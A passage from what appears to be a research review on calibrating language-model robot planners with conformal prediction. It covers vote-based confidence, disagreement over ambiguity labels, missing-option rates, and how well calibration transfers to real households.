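Many of the newest models do not provide the token probabilities that KnowNo uses. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4, each with and without a short reasoning step, and only one of these six configurations returned usable probabilities. The conformal baseline therefore asks the model ten times and uses each option's share of the answers as its confidence. The baseline chooses among four fixed conditions (clear, ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe) instead of generated actions, so no option can be missing, but its results do not show whether a planner would list the right action.

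Votes are often unanimous, which creates a new difficulty. Suppose that in 400 calibration scenarios, all ten votes go to the right condition 90% of the time and to a single wrong one 10% of the time. Every nonconformity score is then 0 or 1. With ε = 0.15 the threshold is 0, so the set always holds only the winning condition. With ε = 0.05 the threshold is 1, so the set always holds all four conditions. The user can no longer get a few more successes by accepting a few more questions. Derner observed a similar all-or-nothing effect with a rule based on how serious each error is. In two of the six configurations, a system that relied on votes alone never carried out a clear instruction.

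The study also shows how much a label can depend on who applies it. Derner took ambiguous tasks from AmbiK but excluded those that involved choosing between interchangeable pieces of tableware, reasoning that a sensible assistant would pick one and act. In a blind check of 80 of the remaining AmbiK items, Derner's choice of action differed from the intended label for 10. AmbiK's annotators agreed with one another more than 95% of the time, but they followed shared guidelines under which every preference was a reason to ask.

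Better models may not remove the need for such tests. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a study of robots that answer questions about their surroundings, found that larger models, reasoning, new prompts and fine-tuning only superficially improved the recognition of ambiguous questions.

### Measuring what the list leaves out

Published missing-option rates for planners are still rare. Wang and colleagues' comparison of generated lists for robot teams, from 2024, gives them directly.

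*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) shows how researchers could obtain such figures routinely, though it studies a different kind of planner, which uses a learned simulator to search for sequences of movements. The researchers ran every final candidate in its own copy of the test environment to separate three causes of failure: no candidate works, a failing candidate scores higher than a working one, or the executed plan fails although the top-scored candidate would have succeeded. On two tasks with a small search, only 24% to 36% of episodes had any successful candidate, and the top-scored candidate succeeded in most of those, so a better selection rule could have gained little. On a third task, the share of episodes with a successful candidate was 14 to 16 percentage points higher than the success rate of the top-scored one.

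In simulation, it is easy to check whether any listed action is right, for example by trying each of four bowls in its own copy of the microwave. On a real robot, a person would have to judge the actions. The labellers already read the whole list to mark the right option, so reporting how often they found none would take no extra labelling.

### From templates to open instructions

Ren and colleagues argue that their method does not depend on the designed distributions and requires only independent samples from whatever distribution the robot will face, even if that distribution is unknown. Designed scenarios help in a first test because the researchers know the true goal, can vary one kind of ambiguity at a time, and can be sure that the calibration and test scenarios are exchangeable. The later experiments with Introspective Planning and *CoFineLLM* also used designed scenarios.

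When exchangeability holds by design, the theorem predicts a success rate near the target. The 0.87 success rate in the kitchen shows that the procedure worked as intended with a real language model and simulated human answers. It does not show that the same threshold would reach 0.85 on instructions that people make up. The other numbers in the table transfer even less well, because the help rate depends on the share of requests with a hidden goal, which the designers chose.

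Results outside the original setting tend to be weaker. Derner fitted a system to household instructions and then used it unchanged in a production cell and on a delivery robot. Its errors were significantly less serious than those of three uncalibrated alternatives in all 18 household comparisons, but in only 9 of 18 comparisons in the new settings, which also had fewer test items. The system relies on calibration data in the same way as conformal planners, although it is not conformal itself.

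Calibration data for a household would have to come from the people who live there. If they give the robot ten instructions a day, collecting 400 takes 40 days, during which the robot has no valid threshold for that home. Consecutive requests in one home are also less independent than random draws from a template, since someone who asks for soup on Monday may ask for the leftovers on Tuesday. Designers could save time by pooling data from many homes, but the guarantee would then hold only on average across homes, and coverage could be much lower for a family with unusual habits.
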